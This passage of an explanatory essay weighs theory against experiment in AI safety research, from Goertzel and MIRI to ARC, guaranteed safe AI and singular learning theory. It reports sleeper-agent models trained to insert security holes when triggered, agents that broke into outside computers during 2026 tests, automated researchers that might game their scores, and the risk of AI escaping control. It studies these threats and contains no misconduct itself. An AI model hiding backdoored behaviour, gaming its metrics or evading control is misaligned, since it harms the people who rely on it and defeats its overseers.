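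He doubted that safety could be proved at all, because proofs apply to a mathematical model of the world, and physicists may revise that model. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, add that philosophers have long tried and failed to formalise morality. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence.) Goertzel had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might keep its original goals as it rewrote itself, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

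His alternative was to let "experiment and theory grow together". Researchers would start with simple systems, such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot helpers, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide whether to go ahead, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to prevent anyone from creating something more dangerous too soon.

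Goertzel and Pitt also wanted builders to start soon, because development would be slower on the computers of 2012 than on later machines, giving theorists more time to keep up. If builders waited, somebody with little interest in ethics could later use much faster machines to rush ahead. This argument assumes that early builders would work on the right kind of system. OpenCog, which Goertzel estimated was about half finished in 2012, combined logical reasoning with several other methods. The systems that worry people in 2026 are mostly large neural networks trained on text, and researchers would have learned little about them from experiments on OpenCog.

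The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with both sides. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, he doubted that a single machine in a basement could suddenly take over the world, and he thought it even less likely that a small, secretive team could constrain such a machine with a provably safe design. He expected future minds to have values that people today would dislike, but he saw little point in trying to prevent this soon. If he is right to doubt a sudden takeover, there will be time for many systems to fail and for many people to respond, which makes trial and error more attractive.

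### The argument from history

Goertzel supported his plan by appealing to several centuries in which experiment and theory had developed together. A cruder version of the argument is now common: people found capable AI methods by experiment and explained them later, if at all, so they will find safe methods the same way.

In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on people's ratings of their answers. People who compared the results preferred a trained model with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Nobody had a theory of why the training carried over so well to new requests, but the researchers could see which answers people disliked, change the training and try again.

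Trial and error worked for deep neural networks, as it did for genetic algorithms, because failures did little harm and researchers could see and repeat them. Many safety problems, such as rude answers and faulty code, also have these features, but an AI deliberately escaping human control might not.

A failure that left nobody able to correct it could do unlimited harm. Aviation pioneers risked their own lives, but a crash didn't stop other people from building better aircraft.

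Failures can also be hard to see. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. Training a model on prompts that provoked the behaviour sometimes made the model better at hiding it. The experiment shows that a model can pass the tests and still behave dangerously, but not that ordinary training creates such models, because the researchers put the behaviour there themselves.

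Even an honest system can have failures too rare to find in testing. If 10,000 independent tests produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million uses a day, a failure rate at that limit would mean 30,000 failures a day. That number is tolerable if the failures are bad restaurant recommendations, but not if they are attacks on a power grid.

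Researchers can repeat a failure most easily when they can restart the system and change one thing at a time. They can do that with a model in a laboratory, but not with a month in which many copies of a model interacted with companies, governments and one another. The historical argument is therefore strong for some safety problems and weak for others, and it is weakest for the one the Institute cared about most, a single failure that nobody could reverse.

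The events of 2026 support Goertzel's reply that weaker systems will fail first and give people a warning. AI agents got into outside organisations' computers during tests, and developers paused some of their training and testing while they added safeguards. People could study these failures and recover from them, roughly as he had described in 2010. But the warning was imperfect, because in one case the victim disclosed the attack before the developer realised that its own agents were responsible.

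### From weak systems to strong ones

Yudkowsky's answer to Goertzel was that lessons from weak systems may stop applying when the system becomes much stronger. He explained this in a 2013 discussion with potential funders and critics, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He trusted statistics when the next trial came from the same source as the earlier ones. After a machine passed 1,000 such trials, he would accept that its chance of failing the next was less than 1 in 1,000 (a common rule of thumb gives 1 in 1,002). But running a superintelligent machine in the real world is not another trial from the same source as tests of a weaker one in a simulation. The stronger machine may have options that never came up in the tests, and it may be able to rewrite its own code, so one bad change could affect everything it does afterwards.

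He concluded that designers must plan for safety from the beginning. If they start with a safe architecture, they can let many of its parts work in any way that gets results. He was much more pessimistic about adding safety to a large system built without it. Muehlhauser thought such a system, a massive jumble of machine-learning methods, was probably the fastest route to general AI.

Two of the others disagreed. Jacob Steinhardt thought it was a matter of degree, and that more technical work on safety would let builders add safety later. He also argued that a system that blindly trusted whatever had worked 10,000 times before would be too fragile to work well in general. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, asked why a neural network for vision should be dangerous just because nobody understood its insides. Yudkowsky said he would accept such a component if it only reported what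 it saw. He worried about components that chose actions, especially actions that changed the system itself.

That distinction is sensible, but it means his argument applies better to some systems than to others. A language model that answers questions is closer to the vision network, while an agent that writes code, runs it and helps to train its successor is closer to the machine he had in mind.

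Researchers can partly test whether lessons carry over. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a weak language model label examples, then trained a much stronger model on those labels. The weak model stood in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the stronger one recovered:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{strong model trained by weak} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers} - \text{weak model}}.$$

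If a weak model scores 60 and a strong model scores 90 when trained on correct answers, the gap is 30 points. A strong model that scores 75 when trained on the weak model's labels has recovered 50 per cent of that gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2. A small change to the training raised this to nearly 80 per cent. The results were much worse when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

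So some supervision carries over, but how much depends on the task. GPT-4 had already learned from a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, so the weak labels may only have brought out knowledge it already had. Real supervisors may lack this advantage, because nobody has comparable text from minds far beyond human ability.

### The Institute's own theory

The Institute worked on several problems that an ideal reasoning machine would face. One was whether a machine could trust an improved version of itself. Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It has to know that whatever the successor proves is true. But Martin Löb had shown in 1955 that a formal system $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true" only if it can already prove $P$ itself:

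$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } T \vdash P.$$

Here $\vdash$ means "proves" and $\Box P$ means that $T$ proves $P$. The AI therefore can't give blanket approval to a successor that reasons with the same axioms. It can approve one with weaker axioms, but after enough generations there may be little left to reason with. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013 and found partial workarounds. MIRI called the result a toy version of one piece of the problem.

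A more general result came in 2016, when Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. For example, if a digit of pi is too hard to calculate yet, a sensible probability that it is 7 is one in ten. Their method learns such patterns well enough that no efficient betting strategy can win an unlimited amount against it while risking only a limited amount. The result is substantial mathematics, but the method is far too slow to use.

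Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, wrote that the Institute's theorems were interesting but had no particular practical implications yet. That is still a fair description of most of them. Language models don't choose their actions by proving theorems about them, so the obstacle from Löb's theorem applies to a kind of AI that hardly anyone is building. Soares never intended people to run the ideal algorithms. He hoped the concepts would help builders whatever design they used, as probability theory had, but there is little sign so far that they have.

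The Institute's own judgments were harsher than Goertzel's. In 2017 it began a new, mostly secret research programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 it reported that this programme had largely failed, because neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. In January 2024 it said that safety research in general was very unlikely to succeed in time. It made public communication and policy its priorities and called on governments to halt development of the most advanced systems.

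Neither announcement settles the dispute in Goertzel's favour. The programme that failed was less purely theoretical than the earlier one, and the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to learn why it failed. The Institute also still thought that people needed much better understanding before building superintelligence, but it had lost confidence that they would get it in time.

### Later attempts at a theory of safety

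Paul Christiano, who had worked on MIRI's early mathematical problems, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. ARC's theorists study the trained networks that people use. They want a formal way to explain a network's behaviour that is easier to find than a proof but more reliable than watching a sample of runs.

In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described a way of reasoning that treats two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Suppose a model does something disastrous only when three internal signals are all on, and each is on for one input in 1,000. If the signals are unrelated, the chance of disaster is one in a billion, and a million random tests would almost certainly miss it. If an analyst then finds that two of the signals always come on together, the estimate rises to one in a million. The researchers set out to find a general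 method for reasoning this way but haven't found one.

In 2024 ARC's Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested two approaches to estimating the probability of very rare outputs in small language models with up to four layers. One fits a simple probability distribution to the model's internal signals and calculates how often they would produce the output. The other searches for inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects for having searched. Both did better than ordinary random tests. Theory had suggested a useful question, but the first approach, which was closer to ARC's theoretical ideas, did not yet do as well as the search.

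Another group wants guarantees for whole AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose three components. A world model describes what an AI's actions would do, a specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI will meet the specification, or puts a limit on the probability that it won't. ARIA, a British government agency, launched a £59 million programme based on similar ideas.

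This kind of guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that the risk is at most one in a million if the model is correct, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model leaves out something important. The proof then limits the total risk only to

$$0.01 + 0.000001,$$

or about 1 per cent. Making the proof ten times as strong would hardly change this. The radio circuit would pass such a check if the world model left out radio waves.

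Size is another difficulty. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of networks meant to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units in its middle layers, compared with many millions in a large language model. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved limits on the error rates of 151 small Transformers that only had to pick the largest number from a short list. The researchers found that shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of how the network worked. Proponents of guarantees therefore have a better chance with narrow tasks, such as keeping an electricity grid within known limits, than with a chatbot that should never help anyone do harm. Goertzel's objection about vague goals applies to the chatbot but not to the grid.

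Singular learning theory began in statistics, with no connection to AI safety. Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which many different settings of the weights give the same answers. Suppose a network's output is $w_1w_2$, the correct output is 0, and both weights lie between −1 and 1. The loss $(w_1w_2)^2$ is below 0.0001 on about 5.6 per cent of the possible settings. For an ordinary bowl-shaped loss, $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the figure is only 0.008 per cent. The theory measures this difference with a number $\lambda$, which is smaller when more settings are nearly as good as the best one. For a learner that weighs all settings by how well they fit $n$ examples, the cost of a solution with average loss $L$ is about

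$$nL + \lambda \log n,$$

and the learner prefers the solution with the lowest cost. If one solution has a loss that is 0.001 higher but a $\lambda$ that is lower by 5, the learner prefers it until it has seen about 54,500 examples. It then switches to the more accurate solution, perhaps quite suddenly.

Safety researchers would like to know when such switches occur, because a model could acquire a new behaviour at the same time. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million weights. Changes in $\lambda$ marked several stages, including one in which the model learned to continue patterns from earlier in the text. This is encouraging because the measurements came from a real network. But the theorems concern an idealised learner, not gradient descent, and nobody has shown that the measurements can warn of dangerous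 behaviour in a large model. Like learning mechanics, this theory might describe training well without explaining a particular model's aims.

Theory-first safety research has produced good questions, some mathematics and a few measurements on small models, but no method that developers depend on to make their most capable systems safe. Empirical researchers have achieved more. They developed the training on human ratings that made chatbots usable, and they can deliberately create hidden failures to test whether a proposed remedy removes them. But they can't guarantee safety either, and most of their evidence comes from systems weaker than those the Institute worries about.

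AI may widen this gap. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers, AI systems that do safety research. Such systems can try many ideas quickly when they can score the results, for example by the recovered share in Burns's experiment. A new definition of what people want is much harder to score. AI could help theorists too, but only after somebody has found the right statement to prove. Like the boat, an automated researcher might also learn to exploit its score, raising it without making anything safer.

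### Whether the theory could arrive in time

The historical lags suggest a rough date for a formal understanding of deep networks. The first proof about NSGA-II came 20 years after the algorithm, and a proof that crossover can help came 31 years after genetic algorithms. A lag of 25 years, between those two, would end in 2037 if counted from 2012, when AlexNet showed what deep networks could do at practical size.

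That date is later than some forecasts for advanced AI and earlier than others. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI gives March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher, which would make the theory nine years late. If AI that outperforms most professionals comes this century, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects it in 2050, 13 years after the theory.

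The 2037 estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from the demonstrations of 1986 gives 2011, when nobody had such a theory, and counting from GPT-3 gives 2045, so a range is better than a single date. If the theory arrives between 10 and 40 years after 2012, with every date equally likely, about 25 years of that range remain, since it hasn't arrived by October 2026. The chance that it arrives by March 2028 is then about 6 per cent, rising to about 92 per cent by 2050. These numbers come almost entirely from the assumed range, which also excludes the possibility that no such theory ever appears.

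The comparison may also overstate what theory can do. Most of the early results covered simplified versions of a method, and a first proof like the one for NSGA-II would be far too little to make a powerful AI safe. Theorists also had a working method to study when they began, whereas a safety theory would have to be ready before anyone builds the dangerous system. Nuclear physicists did have their theory ready in time, but they could measure the relevant quantities in small piles of uranium, and nobody yet knows which quantities to measure in small AI systems.

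On the other hand, few people have worked on these theories, and a shortage of theorists probably lengthened the NSGA-II lag too. *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar, 2016) distinguishes unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they can't. It isn't clear yet which kind of problem the theory of AI safety is, and a larger effort would be one way to find out.

### Starting early, partial theory and slowing down

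If theory usually takes decades, people who want it by 2040 should have started already. Starting early is fairly cheap, since a few dozen theorists cost far less than one large data centre. But early work can easily end up being about the wrong kind of machine, as happened with the Institute's theory and with the systems Goertzel built. Early theorists can reduce this risk by testing their ideas on the networks that exist at the time, as Wu and Hilton did, and dropping those that perform worse than simpler methods.

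A partial theory can be useful even if a complete one comes too late. Builders of the first reactors didn't understand everything that would happen inside them, but they could predict when a chain reaction would start, and they left a margin for surprises. A similar result for AI might let developers predict how quickly a particular kind of hidden behaviour becomes more common as models grow. They could then limit access or stop a training run before the behaviour reached a dangerous level. They would still need containment and monitoring that work even when the prediction is wrong.

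The case for slowing development depends on how soon dangerous systems will arrive and on what people do with the extra time. Suppose such a system is due in 2030 and the theory in 2037. A seven-year delay would be enough only if theorists kept working at the same speed. If a ban halved their speed by depriving them of new models and computing power, they would need 14 years. A pause that stops the largest training runs but lets researchers study existing models would avoid much of this problem.

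Goertzel and Pitt thought that governments wouldn't manage even a simple ban. Before a dramatic breakthrough, officials would struggle to tell dangerous research from ordinary software, and after one, rival countries would be too eager for the benefits. Breaking a ban on AI would also be easier to hide than a nuclear test. The pauses of 2026 show that companies will sometimes stop work after a visible failure, but those pauses were voluntary and limited, unlike an agreement that could last until 2037.

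Goertzel stressed that delay also does harm, since advanced AI might cure diseases. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 300 million avoidable deaths, equal to nearly 4 per cent of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 4 percentage points. Someone who accepts the Institute's premises would think that reduction easy to achieve, but Goertzel would not, because he thought its researchers had shown only that disaster was possible.
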